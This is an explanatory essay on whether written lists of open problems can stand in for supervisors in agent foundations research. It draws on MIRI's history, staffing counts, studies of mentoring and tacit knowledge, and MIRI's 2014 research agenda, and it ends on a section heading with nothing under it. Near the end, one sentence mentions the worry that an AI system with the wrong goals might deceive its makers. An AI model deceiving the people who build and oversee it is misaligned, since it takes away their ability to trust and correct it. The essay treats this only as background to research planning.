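# Open problem lists as a substitute for research supervision in agent foundations

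## Agent foundations and its shortage of supervisors

Agent foundations is conceptual and formal research on agency, reasoning and decision-making. Researchers pursue it to help with AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or an AI system far more capable than today's. The work looks more like mathematics and philosophy than engineering. Researchers write definitions, try to prove theorems about them, and discard definitions that have unwanted consequences. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, published the field's first agenda in 2014 and for years employed its largest team.

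Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of AI safety work, says that agent foundations researchers want to make agency, the strength of optimisation, decision theory, abstractions and concepts precise. They hope to understand optimising systems in general, whatever they are made of, and to learn which properties an aligned one must have and which it cannot have. Designers could then use those results to build systems that stay safe even while they reason about themselves. Some people define the field more broadly than others. In a 2023 dialogue on how to strengthen it, Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and a researcher who posts as mattmacdermott included any conceptual or formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment, not only the decision theory and logic that MIRI had favoured.

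### A program that must predict its own copy

Suppose two computers run the same program on the same input, and each must print either "cooperate" or "defect" without communicating. Each earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 points and the other earns nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and on the usual analysis a player should defect, because defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does. But these two players run the same code on the same input, so they print the same word. Either both earn 2 points or both earn 1, and a program that follows the usual analysis earns 1.

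The program would do better to predict its copy before choosing. It can't do this by running the copy's code, because the copy would also run its own copy's code, and so on without end. The program could instead reason about the code without running it, but it would then have every fact that determines the answer and still not know the answer. Researchers call this logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from known facts because working it out takes too much computation. Standard theories of rational agents usually leave it out because they assume an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, an older web page about its research, said that poor understanding of agents without this ability may be the largest obstacle to a formal theory of reliable general-purpose agents.

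A second difficulty is that, to choose, the program has to work out what would happen if it printed "defect", even though its code already determines what it prints. If the code in fact prints "cooperate", the supposition that it prints "defect" is as false as a wrong sum in arithmetic, and standard decision theory has no rule for reasoning from such a supposition. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)*, a long essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, connects this problem to the size of the world. An embedded agent is smaller than the world and made of the same material. A large enough world may contain other copies of the agent, and then there is no clear line between what the agent does and what the world does.

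Researchers have made progress on parts of the problem. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's strategy. In his approach, however, two programs with different text could not recognise each other as partners, even if they made the same decisions. Researchers at MIRI got round this with provability logic, which deals with what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Researchers are still publishing papers on the prediction half of the problem. Suppose a reasoner's hypotheses cover every universe that a computer can approximate in a certain way. A computer cannot approximate the reasoner itself in that way, so the hypotheses leave out any universe that contains a copy of the reasoner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) fixes this by giving the agents a reflective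 oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. With it, several agents can hold consistent predictions of themselves and of each other. No one can build the device, so the result is about idealised agents.

### Whether it matters for safety

In a short case for the field, mattmacdermott makes three claims. First, most accounts of how AI could go badly wrong involve agents pursuing goals that people don't want them to pursue. Second, existing formal theories of agency do little to help people understand or prevent this. Third, better theories look attainable, mainly because so few people have spent time looking for them. Of these, mattmacdermott considers only the first two fairly uncontroversial.

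Most of the disagreement is about the third step, especially experiments. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) wrote that he could hardly imagine an experiment that would help him. He argued that the dangerous agents he wants to understand did not yet exist, and that the field lacks understanding of facts it already has. He compared this to the work of Alan Turing, who developed the theory of computation in 1936 without building prototypes, and whose theory then applied to machines made of any material.

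In a long reply under the essay, a commenter disputed the comparison, arguing that computation has a compact and elegant definition but many other intuitive notions never got one, and that people remember the successes. The commenter added that a theory of agents can be tested on humans and on AI models, which anyone can query cheaply. If the theory tells us nothing about either, there is little reason to trust it about a third kind of agent. Another commenter responded with a list of concepts that began in armchair reasoning, from Galileo's relativity to information theory, and noted that most experiments also produce nothing useful.

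The critic's point about existing agents is harder to answer. A partial answer is that the mathematics may apply to them too. Dovetail (2025), the small research group that Altair helps to lead, tells applicants that its work involves no machine learning as such but that its theorems should apply to machine-learning systems. If they do, somebody can eventually check the theorems against those systems. Nobody can know before trying whether agency will turn out to be as tidy as computation, and whether a person thinks the field is worthwhile depends largely on their guess about this.

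Others accept that the questions are good but doubt that anybody can answer them before very capable AI arrives. MIRI itself came to hold this view.

### The field after MIRI stepped back

MIRI began to focus on agent foundations in 2013. Between 2017 and 2020 it worked mainly on other, engineering-heavy research, and in its 2024 strategy update it put policy and communications first. Its newsletter that June announced that it was parting with the agent foundations team. According to MIRI (2024), its leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's financial sponsorship, before deciding to separate completely. An employee explained in the discussion below the newsletter that the leadership as a whole did not have enough hope in the work to keep supporting it, though he was glad the work existed.

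MIRI now mostly tries to stop the race to superintelligence. Its December 2025 appeal to donors describes a communications team, a governance team and a small amount of in-house technical alignment research that it still supports (MIRI, 2025). As of November 2026, MIRI's *Research* page calls alignment research "a fairly small part of our activities" because, it says, such research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone too slowly and was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. Neither page lists agent foundations among its current projects. MIRI's judgement is more about the speed of the research than its quality. One MIRI employee, speaking personally in a comment on the fundraiser, called the old team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that have become basic to discussions of agency.

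Few people still work in agent foundations. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of staff at safety organisations as of September 2025, lists four organisations in the field. MIRI had more than half of the listed posts (10 of 18 full-time equivalents), but it is marked as closed in 2024. The other three are Dovetail with 5, CORAL (the group around the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy) with 2, and Orthogonal with 1. Together they have 8 of the about 620 people in technical AI safety, a little over one per cent.

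The count is rough because its staff numbers are estimates from the organisations' websites, and it misses anyone who works alone on a grant or inside a university. Arb Research names eight people in agent foundations proper, including Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat. It lists several closely related agendas separately, with 3 full-time equivalents for Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and between 1 and 10 each for work on natural abstractions and on agents that modify themselves safely. These groups overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. The field's own conference, held at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, is another indication of its size. Iliad planned for about 35 attendees at the third meeting in March 2026, according to its *Announcing* post, with five days of subjects from decision theory to causality. A fair guess seems to be a few dozen active researchers, most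 of them outside any organisation devoted to the subject.

Iliad also runs a month-long taught course, in which agent foundations is one topic among several, and a fellowship of about three months that pairs each participant with a mentor. Applications were strong enough in 2026 that Iliad opened three extra cohorts, starting in October, November and December (Iliad, 2026). These fellowships cover applied mathematics for alignment generally, so it is unclear how many places go to agent foundations. Dovetail's fellowship focuses much more closely on agent foundations and is much smaller, with two leaders for a group of four to six. It is funded by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

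### How scarce supervisors are

Supervision here means repeated contact in which an experienced researcher helps a junior one choose problems, change course and judge results. There is decent evidence that it is in short supply across AI safety. For a study published in 2026, MATS Research, part of an organisation that places junior researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025 about what talent they needed. The interviewees reported that many able juniors are entering the field, but that technical organisations have too few senior people to develop them. Each senior can take only a limited number before the quality of mentoring drops, even where there is money to hire more.

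Employers respond by hiring people who need almost no supervision. They rely above all on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from a colleague who has, because a bad hire would take up supervision time they cannot spare. They also said three-month fellowships were often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close guidance. They considered research taste the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. It is the ability to tell which questions and partial results are worth pursuing before there is proof. They expected it to become more valuable as AI tools take over routine technical work.

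MATS Research acknowledges that its study is a synthesis of impressions, without statistics. The interviewees were team leads, programme leads, founders and others on the hiring side. The study did not interview juniors, who could have described what they lacked and what they managed without. MATS Research also runs mentoring programmes, so it has some stake in the conclusion that mentoring is the bottleneck. Still, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a separate overview, describes much the same shortage in technical research, with a good supply of young people but too few seniors to mentor them.

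The finding holds for AI safety as a whole. The MATS study never mentions agent foundations, and much of the advice, such as practice with large production codebases, is irrelevant to people who prove theorems. The evidence for agent foundations is thinner and comes mostly from one place.

In a retrospective from early 2025, Altair described the first Dovetail fellowship, which he led alone. He had 14 applications, interviewed 4 people and accepted 3, who joined one person from an earlier project. Those he turned away included some whose interests were too far from his own and some whose mathematics was too advanced for him to help. Each of the four fellows took up a different project, and he could not keep up with the technical detail of all four, even though he had set some of the projects himself. Getting people up to speed took about three months, the whole planned length of the fellowship.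 The group produced explanatory posts and two small original results, but no papers. Altair added that in three years of research he had not produced a result of his own.

One leader's account of four fellows matters in a field this small, where Dovetail makes up more than half of the organised staff in the September 2025 count. Dovetail is just as frank in its later advertisement, which tells applicants that "No one is an expert in agent foundations" and offers two to five meetings a week because the research problems take so long to convey.

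The shortage also seems to have a different cause here. Employers in the MATS study described having money but too few senior researchers to spend it on, while agent foundations has some senior researchers but little funding for them. After MIRI let its team go, the Agent Foundations Field Network was created for several former members. It received only small grants, and one of those involved wrote in the discussion of the newsletter that individuals would probably have to seek funding separately. Researchers in that position can still do research, but they have no staff or students and little reason to take any on. Ammann and mattmacdermott discussed finding senior people in neighbouring sciences and sending them juniors who already know the alignment literature. That could add experienced researchers, though they would at first be new to the problems they were supervising.

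An easier remedy is to write the problems down. A problem list is a published set of open questions meant for people other than its author. MIRI's 2014 agenda was an early example, and Dovetail's advertisement contains a short one. One item on Dovetail's list is to extend a particular theorem in information theory from a single time step to several. Another is to make progress on formalising the fragility of value, roughly the idea that a small error in stating what people value could lose most of it. An outsider who knows the right mathematics could start on the first problem right away. It is much less clear how they would approach the second, though Dovetail's fellows have the weekly meetings to help them.

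Can a written list of open problems replace enough of a supervisor's work for a capable newcomer to produce useful results in agent foundations largely alone? If it can replace only part, which part, and for which kinds of problem?

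## What a supervisor supplies and which parts a written list could replace

A doctoral student in mathematics may meet a supervisor every week for several years. Much of what the supervisor does in these meetings looks trivial, such as suggesting a paper, asking why the student expects a lemma to hold, or remembering that somebody tried the same approach and got nowhere. A written list could replace some parts of this job much better than others.

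### The parts of the job

Lists exist mainly to help people choose a problem. A newcomer can't easily tell which open questions matter, which ones someone has already answered and which are hopeless. A senior researcher often can, and can write down the good ones. But a list can only state what each problem requires, so readers have to judge for themselves whether they suit it. Altair, by contrast, could turn away applicants who were a poor match for him.

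Text does even better at pointing people to background material, because most of that material is already text. *Important, actionable research questions*, a list meant to bring strategic clarity about AI, tells readers to acquire the background first and includes an appendix on how to do so and how long it might take. AI tools also help. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that anyone now entering a field without using language models is making a mistake.

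A supervisor is much harder to replace once the work starts to go wrong. Someone who has been stuck for two months may be a week from a proof or may be attempting the impossible, and the two can feel the same. A supervisor who has seen the approach fail can say so in a minute. A list's author can describe known failed approaches, which would save readers some time, but can't foresee the new ones readers will invent. Supervisors with too many students also do this badly, and for Altair four were already too many.

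Whether a written list can replace a supervisor in judging results depends on the problem. If the list asks for a proof of a stated theorem, the written statement is nearly enough, because a proof's correctness does not depend on who reads it. If it asks for a good definition of what it means for an agent to have a goal, the author has to explain what would make a definition good, and may not know. A well-posed problem avoids this because its terms are defined and a competent stranger could recognise a solution without asking the author.

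Research taste covers more than choosing a problem. In *My Research Process* (2025), Nanda defines it as the intuitions and judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project, such as which anomalies to explore, and he thinks people mostly learn it. According to his earlier *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), they learn it by trying things, predicting what will happen and seeing where they were wrong. A mentor speeds this up by supplying "supervised data", the machine-learning term for examples that come with the right answers. A problem list supplies a little of this data, since each entry records somebody's judgement that a question is worth asking. But it covers only the first decision in a project and gives readers no feedback on their own decisions. This lack of feedback is probably a bigger problem in agent foundations than in Nanda's field, where a quick experiment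 can correct a bad guess, because it may take months to find out that a definition is useless.

Finally, a supervisor vouches for the junior to employers and funders. No list can provide the personal recommendation that employers look for, but somebody who solved a listed problem alone might partly make up for lacking one if the problem was known to be hard and the solution was public, because employers could check it.

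### The argument for lists

The case for lists does not require text to do all of this. It needs four premises:

1. What junior researchers mainly lack is a problem worth their time.
2. A senior researcher can write such a problem so that a stranger understands it.
3. The stranger can tell progress from failure unaided.
4. Writing the problem costs seniors less than supervising the same people.

If all four are true, a field with few seniors and many juniors should publish lists. If only the fourth is false, lists still work but don't save anyone time. If one of the others is false, juniors may spend months on work that is useful to no one. Nobody seems to have tested the argument directly by giving some newcomers to agent foundations a list and others a supervisor. The closest evidence comes from physics and mathematics.

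### Whether juniors mainly lack a problem

A problem may be the easiest thing for a supervisor to supply, which is one reason to doubt the first premise. Dovetail's first fellows had problems to work on and still needed months of preparation. Juniors might also solve only the easiest problems on a list. *The Field of AI Alignment*, a critical essay, argues that alignment researchers tend to work on easy problems instead of the ones that could plausibly determine whether humanity survives.

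A defender of lists can reply that a list's author can leave off anything that is easy and unimportant. The premise that juniors lack only a question is also more plausible for someone with a doctorate in mathematical logic, who already knows how to prove theorems, than for an undergraduate, who lacks much more.

Some evidence comes from young mathematicians whose professors were suddenly dismissed in Nazi Germany. Normally it is hard to tell how much good professors help, because talented students seek them out and might have done well anywhere. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) gets around this problem by studying these dismissals. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, among them John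 von Neumann and Richard Courant. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

The students had not caused any of this. Waldinger could therefore compare how their results changed after 1933 in departments that the dismissals had affected differently. The data covered 690 people who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. As a measure of a department's quality, Waldinger used the average number of citations to its professors' articles from 1925 to 1932. A rise of one standard deviation in quality had these effects:

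| Outcome for the student | Average for all students | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Was ever cited | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and the students were proving theorems, which is closer to agent foundations than laboratory science is. Times Higher Education reported that the students of highly cited professors suffered most. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the productivity of established professors depended on the quality of their co-authors but not on the quality of their department. Young researchers depend more on the people around them, apparently because they don't yet have a network elsewhere.

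The evidence bears on the first premise less directly than it seems to. All the students still had a department, so Waldinger was comparing better supervision with worse, and his measure also covers everything else a good department offers. Some of the effect on careers may come from vouching, since a professor who had fled abroad could do less to help a student find a post in Germany. Most important, good professors also supply good problems, and if those were what the students lost, the results support the premise. Students usually spent about three years on a dissertation, so those who finished in 1934 probably had a topic before the dismissals and those who finished in 1938 probably did not. Comparing these two groups might help separate the problem from the rest of supervision, but the main figures combine them. The study is good evidence that juniors need something from nearby seniors,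 but it does little to show whether a list could provide it.

### What a stranger can learn from the page

One difficulty for the second premise is that experts know more than they can write down. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, gave the example of the letter x in algebra. A pupil has to know that x means the same in chalk as in ink, and that it keeps its value within one problem but not necessarily in the next. Nobody teaches this as a list of rules, and a complete list would be endless.

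Collins studied how physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. It was not especially difficult or expensive to build. Someone who had built the simpler version before could make another in a few days, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at all of them. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories where the technique had come from.

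Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser.

Competing laboratories deliberately held some things back in their articles, but often the experts themselves didn't know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser electrodes and implied that they had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found them impossible to make. A third filed them roughly to shape from templates and a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

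Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reported that Western physicists needed about twenty years to repeat some Russian measurements of sapphire. He attributed at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

This may count less against problem lists than it appears to, because the laser articles described a solution that readers wanted to copy, whereas a list describes a problem and leaves the solution to them. Knowledge of the laser problem seems to have spread easily. In the late 1960s laboratories around the world were trying to make gas lasers work at higher pressure, and Collins mentions that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. They apparently needed no instructions to get that far. But these laboratories were experienced, and a newcomer to agent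 foundations is more like somebody who has never built a laser.

Collins also warned that his case was probably unusually favourable to his thesis, because the field was new and its know-how was visible in physical objects. Theorists say they get most of their information from formal publications, though he suspected that they don't notice their other sources. William Thurston, himself a theorist, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that one specialist can often explain a new theorem to another in minutes. The same proof takes an hour as a lecture, and hours or days to read as a paper of 15 or 20 pages. In conversation people draw, gesture and ask questions, so they can concentrate on whatever the listener doesn't understand, while a paper has to explain everything at the same length to every reader.

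Thurston had tried two ways of writing. As a young man he proved major theorems in a subject called foliations and published them in dense papers that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years people were advising each other not to enter the field because he was "cleaning it out", although he thought many approachable questions remained. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he was slow to publish proofs, gave many talks, and wrote notes that tried to convey how he thought. The mailing list for the notes grew to about 1,200 people, many groups held seminars on them, and this time the field grew. He concluded that mathematicians had wanted his ways of thinking more than his proof.

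Thurston's notes offer some encouragement for lists, since they were only text and reached far more people than he could have supervised. But readers typically told him that their seminar had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. He also found that some parts of his proof took two minutes to explain to topologists and an hour to explain to analysts, while other parts were quicker to explain to analysts. Whether a reader the author has never met understands a problem therefore depends on the background the author wrote for, and a list written for every background may not work well for any of them.

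Thurston's essay is one man's recollection, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was defending his own work against published criticism. *As Thurston Says* compares the essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who describe their practice very differently. Thurston himself thought that geometry was especially hard to put on paper and that some algebraic or symbolic fields relied much more on documents. Parts of agent foundations, such as the work on provability logic, are also symbolic.

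Other parts don't yet have an agreed language. In *Agent foundations*, Altair wrote that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects they should study. Readers can't fall back on standard definitions, so how a problem's author thinks matters more. In an online discussion, *What's in your list of unsolved problems in AI alignment*, one contributor asked what the right mathematical language was for discussing modularity and boundaries. Another understood the wording but objected that the question was ill-posed, since several kinds of mathematics can express both ideas. Defining "right" might have settled the disagreement, but finding that definition may be most of the problem.

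### Telling progress from failure alone

The laser builders at least knew when they had failed. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not work, and they gave up without being able to explain why. They could not tell from the failure whether they were one adjustment away from success or had misunderstood something basic. In another case, a physicist from the original Canadian laboratory saw that a laser's success depended on a property of its transformer that people had thought insignificant. He said he could see this only because of his previous experience.

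A mathematician often lacks a clear test of what counts as a proof. Thurston recalled that as a new graduate student he did not really understand what a proof was. He learned from seminars, papers and other students which facts he could use without proving them. The specialists all knew that some published theorems were false, and some accepted facts had no written source. A person working alone from a library would have no way of knowing either.

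Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked Thurston's essay, wrote in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that informal channels might be enough for a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power, but that he should be careful about extrapolating to other people's needs. If they are right, ordinary mathematicians depend more on rigorous written work than Thurston thought, which helps the case for lists. A stranger who has proved a precisely stated theorem can also now have software check every step, which Thurston expected to become possible.

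The third premise is fairly safe for a finished proof. It is much weaker for a half-finished one, because no software can determine whether three promising lemmas are the start of a solution or a distraction. It is weakest for definitions, because a newcomer may write one that is consistent and even elegant, but that an experienced researcher would immediately see fails to capture the intended concept.

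### What a list costs its author

The fourth premise is less obvious than it looks, because one page can serve any number of readers but some of them will write back. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that invitations to conferences and lectures had stopped his development work for a year, and that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement. The British laboratory that helped most of the others became less accessible as enquiries became a burden. A list could burden its author in the same way, particularly if it attracts long, confident and mistaken solutions.

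Whether a list saves supervisors time depends partly on how much of the resulting work they have to assess. Suppose, using invented numbers, that supervision takes two hours a week, or about 100 hours a year for each junior, and that a good list takes 200 hours to write. Writing the list then takes as long as supervising two people for a year. If ten people work from it and never contact the author, it takes a fifth of the time that supervising them for a year would. If fifty people each send in an attempt that takes four hours to assess, the author spends another 200 hours, possibly on people who would never have got a place with a supervisor. The author can refuse to read the attempts, but then somebody else has to judge them.

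The best reply is that the author can control much of this work. The author can answer one reader's question with a clarification for everyone, and readers can check each other's work, as participants in Thurston's seminars did. Precise problems also take less time to judge, especially if a computer can check the solution. The author therefore saves the most time on problems where the third premise already holds. Vague problems are quicker to write but may take far more time afterwards.

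### Borrowing seniors from other sciences

Problem lists are meant to reduce the need for supervisors, whereas the 2023 dialogue between Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and mattmacdermott was about how to find more of them. Asked what to do with two capable staff and $500,000, mattmacdermott proposed "Reverse MATS", an inversion of the usual mentoring programme. A junior who had read widely about alignment would work as something like a research assistant to an experienced scientist in, say, information theory or complexity science. Together they would look for a connection between the two subjects that might lead to a new research agenda.

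The proposal divides the supervisor's job between two people. The senior scientist has research taste and can tell when a project is failing. The junior knows the background, including points that are obvious to alignment researchers but easy for an outsider to miss. For example, the signal used to train an AI system is not necessarily the goal the system ends up with. A busy senior scientist new to the field could build a whole research programme on the assumption that the two are the same, and a junior who had read the literature could prevent this.

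Ammann agreed with the diagnosis but doubted that the scheme should centre on juniors. She thought finding the right seniors would take workshops and personal networks, and she had seen people become so absorbed in puzzles about agency that they stopped connecting them to AI risk. According to mattmacdermott, approaching people who already had some interest in alignment would be feasible, but persuading someone with none would be much harder. No good introductory text made the case in a way that an academic could use to justify a project. Gietelink Oldenziel added that academics are persuaded by ideas rather than money, and that they have to believe a problem is tractable, interesting and open to attack by the methods they know.

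A good problem list could meet much of that demand. A professor of information theory already has taste, technique and a reputation, and may need only a clear statement of what alignment researchers want to know. The first premise applies better to such a person than to most junior researchers.

*What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* contained no such statement, and a reader complained in a comment that the participants had discussed mentorship programmes and grants while nobody looked at the technical problems. The reader wanted a different dialogue that would start with the most important problems, stated as specifically as possible, and then cover which techniques had shown promise and which problems needed people from other fields. The reader thought that efforts to build a field depend on whether its problems are important and tractable, even before researchers agree on an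 approach. One of the participants agreed and offered to take part.

Another commenter on the same page warned against emphasising narrow, concrete problems before anyone knows what the basic concepts are. That commenter argued that this could lead everybody to think alike, and that Darwin, Faraday and Shannon had all begun with open-ended exploration. The first commenter's examples suggest that both had a point. One was the problem of finding a sound notion of "goals with limited scope", such as wanting to finish a task without taking over the world to make sure of it. People have such goals all the time, the first commenter noted, but nobody could yet say precisely what a definition would have to satisfy.

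## What makes a problem well posed, tested on MIRI's 2014 agenda

How useful a problem list is without its author depends largely on how many of its problems are like proving a stated theorem rather than searching for a definition of limited-scope goals.

### Recognising a solution without the author

Jacques Hadamard introduced the mathematical meaning of "well posed" in the early twentieth century for equations that describe physical systems, such as the flow of heat through a metal bar. A problem is well posed if a solution exists, is unique, and varies continuously with the data. Predicting the bar's later temperature from its current one meets the last condition, because a small error in the measurement causes only a small error in the prediction. Working backwards from the later temperature to the earlier one fails it, because very different starting states can lead to almost the same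 result.

This is too strict for research problems. Nobody knows beforehand whether an open problem has a solution, and a proof that none exists is often a good answer. Uniqueness matters less, since someone who asks for an algorithm will usually accept any that works. The condition about small changes carries over better. If a slight change in wording turns a solvable problem into an impossible one, the author has to word it very carefully, and a reader can't safely guess what the author meant.

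Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, came closer to what a list needs. He collected six features of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, together with a mechanical way to apply it. The others concern whether the solver can represent every relevant state, move and piece of knowledge, whether the representation matches the real world, and whether the computation required is practicable. He thought there was no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that how well structured a problem is also depends on the solver's power.

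Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem was designing a house. The client mentions a number of rooms and a budget, and the architect supplies nearly all the other requirements along the way. When thinking about the heating, for instance, the architect remembers to find out how cold the winters get. Each small part of the job then becomes a fairly definite problem, although the whole job never was one. Simon agreed that much of the effort goes into giving a problem its structure. But he rejected the conclusion some people draw from such cases, that the real work lies there, because then a series of similar tasks would be difficult only the first time.

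Architects can do this because they have learned what houses need. A newcomer to agent foundations knows far fewer of the requirements, so a vague problem is vaguer to them than to the person who wrote it. An author can help by dividing the problem up. Simon quoted an old account of how the British navy designed a battleship, with about fourteen departments each working on their own part, such as the guns or the engines. Their requirements usually conflicted, and the officers had to meet face to face to settle the differences. An author could list the parts of a research problem separately in the same way, but somebody would still have to fit the answers together.

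A problem on a published list is well posed enough if someone with the right background, but no knowledge of the author's unwritten preferences, could recognise a solution without asking the author. This test keeps the most important of Simon's features but does not require mechanical checking, and like his, it is a matter of degree.

A well-posed problem can be hard. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it. A well-posed problem can also be unimportant. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens by asking for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. The question has exactly one right answer, but Yuan knew of nobody with the computing power to find it, and mathematicians would learn little from knowing it.

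Being well posed is also different from being formal. Fermat's Last Theorem is just as clear in ordinary words as in symbols, and a problem full of symbols can still be vague. At a MIRI workshop in December 2013, participants looked for the best way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Hahn (2013) wrote up some of the results in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*. He defined exactly what kind of function they wanted and the conditions it must satisfy, but no one at the workshop could define "best".

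It helps to sort open problems by what the solver has to deliver, using three labels that are not standard in the field:

- A proof problem is a question with fixed definitions that a proof or a counterexample settles. Fermat's Last Theorem was one.
- A construction problem is a request for an object that meets stated requirements, such as a sorting algorithm that never needs more than a certain number of comparisons.
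- A definition problem is a request for the right formal definition or the right requirements, which nobody knows yet.

Strangers can check answers to proof and construction problems, but they may be unable to tell whether a proposed definition is the right one.

The Entscheidungsproblem (German for "decision problem"), one of the best-known problems in logic, shows how a definition problem can be hidden inside another kind of problem. David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann posed it in 1928, asking for a procedure that would decide, in a finite number of steps, whether any given formula of first-order logic is true under every interpretation. It looks like a construction problem, and a positive answer would have been easy to recognise, because any logician could have followed the steps of the procedure and checked a proof that it always worked. Logicians did find such procedures for several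 restricted classes of formulas.

But the answer was no, and a proof that no procedure exists has to cover all possible procedures. In 1928 nobody had defined an effective procedure. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each supplied a definition in 1936, and the rest of the proof was then comparatively short. Although the two definitions cover exactly the same procedures, Kurt Gödel, probably the leading logician of the time, was not convinced by Church's until he saw Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. So in 1928 the Entscheidungsproblem was well posed only for someone who hoped to answer yes.

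The Entscheidungsproblem still did well as a listed problem. Turing heard about it in a lecture course at Cambridge, worked out his answer largely by himself, and finished his paper at 23. So newcomers can sometimes solve definition problems alone, although we shouldn't expect many newcomers like Turing.

### What the 2014 agenda was for

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's agenda, describes research that people could do before anyone had built, or knew how to build, AI systems smarter than humans. It first appeared as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, according to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*. MIRI announced the new title in 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a second one about machine learning, and the term "agent foundations" comes from that title.

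The agenda starts from three challenges: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals people give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. Soares and Fallenstein wanted more than evidence that such a system behaved well in tests. They wanted to know exactly what problem it was supposed to solve, and why anyone should expect it to solve that problem outside the tests. The second question had to wait for practical designs, but they thought researchers could already start on the first.

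Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued in an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, that no mere machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a machine searches a tree of all possible moves and replies. The full tree is far too large for any computer to search, but Shannon's solution defined what practical chess programs should approximate.

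The comparison with chess explains Soares and Fallenstein's purpose well, but chess already had a definition of winning. Poe knew what checkmate was, so he could have recognised a machine that won. Soares and Fallenstein still had to ask which measure would capture how well an agent performs in the real world, and they also lacked an equivalent of the game tree.

MIRI wanted outsiders to work on the agenda. Its web page for the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, expresses the hope that the open problems will guide researchers eager to do early work on alignment. Six longer papers and an annotated bibliography support the overview, and nearly every problem statement ends with a reference to a fuller discussion. It would therefore be unfair to judge the agenda as only a page of questions.

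Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that they considered tractable, uncrowded, focused, and impossible to delegate safely to AI systems. Uncrowded meant that few people were already working on a topic, so they left out program verification, which means proving that software does what its designers intended. Focused meant that the results would help with alignment in particular and not just make AI systems more capable. They admitted that some of their topics sounded like general AI theory, but argued that progress on these would still help alignment most. Muehlhauser (2015), then MIRI's executive director, listed only three of the criteria in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, leaving out focus.

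Tractability is the criterion that sounds most like being well posed. Soares and Fallenstein used "tractable" for open problems that are concrete and allow immediate progress, though they were less sure that anyone could solve them completely. Muehlhauser added that the work should be technical wherever possible, so that researchers could show clear progress. For example, they might take a problem that nobody could solve even with unlimited computing power and find a formal solution that works given such power.

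A problem can meet this standard without being well posed. Colleagues who talk every week can make progress on a vague question, and agree that they have, as long as they share a sense of what they are looking for. None of the criteria covers whether someone outside the group could recognize that progress.

The criterion about delegation may even have worked against well-posed problems. It was based partly on the worry that an AI system with the wrong goals might deceive its makers, which doesn't apply to human volunteers. But Soares and Fallenstein also thought it risky to hand over a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. They suggested that people who understand probability theory could ask a very capable system for better and better approximations to it, while people who don't could only ask for good ways to revise how confident one is about claims. A human volunteer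 given the vaguer request would have much the same difficulty.

### The fourteen technical problems

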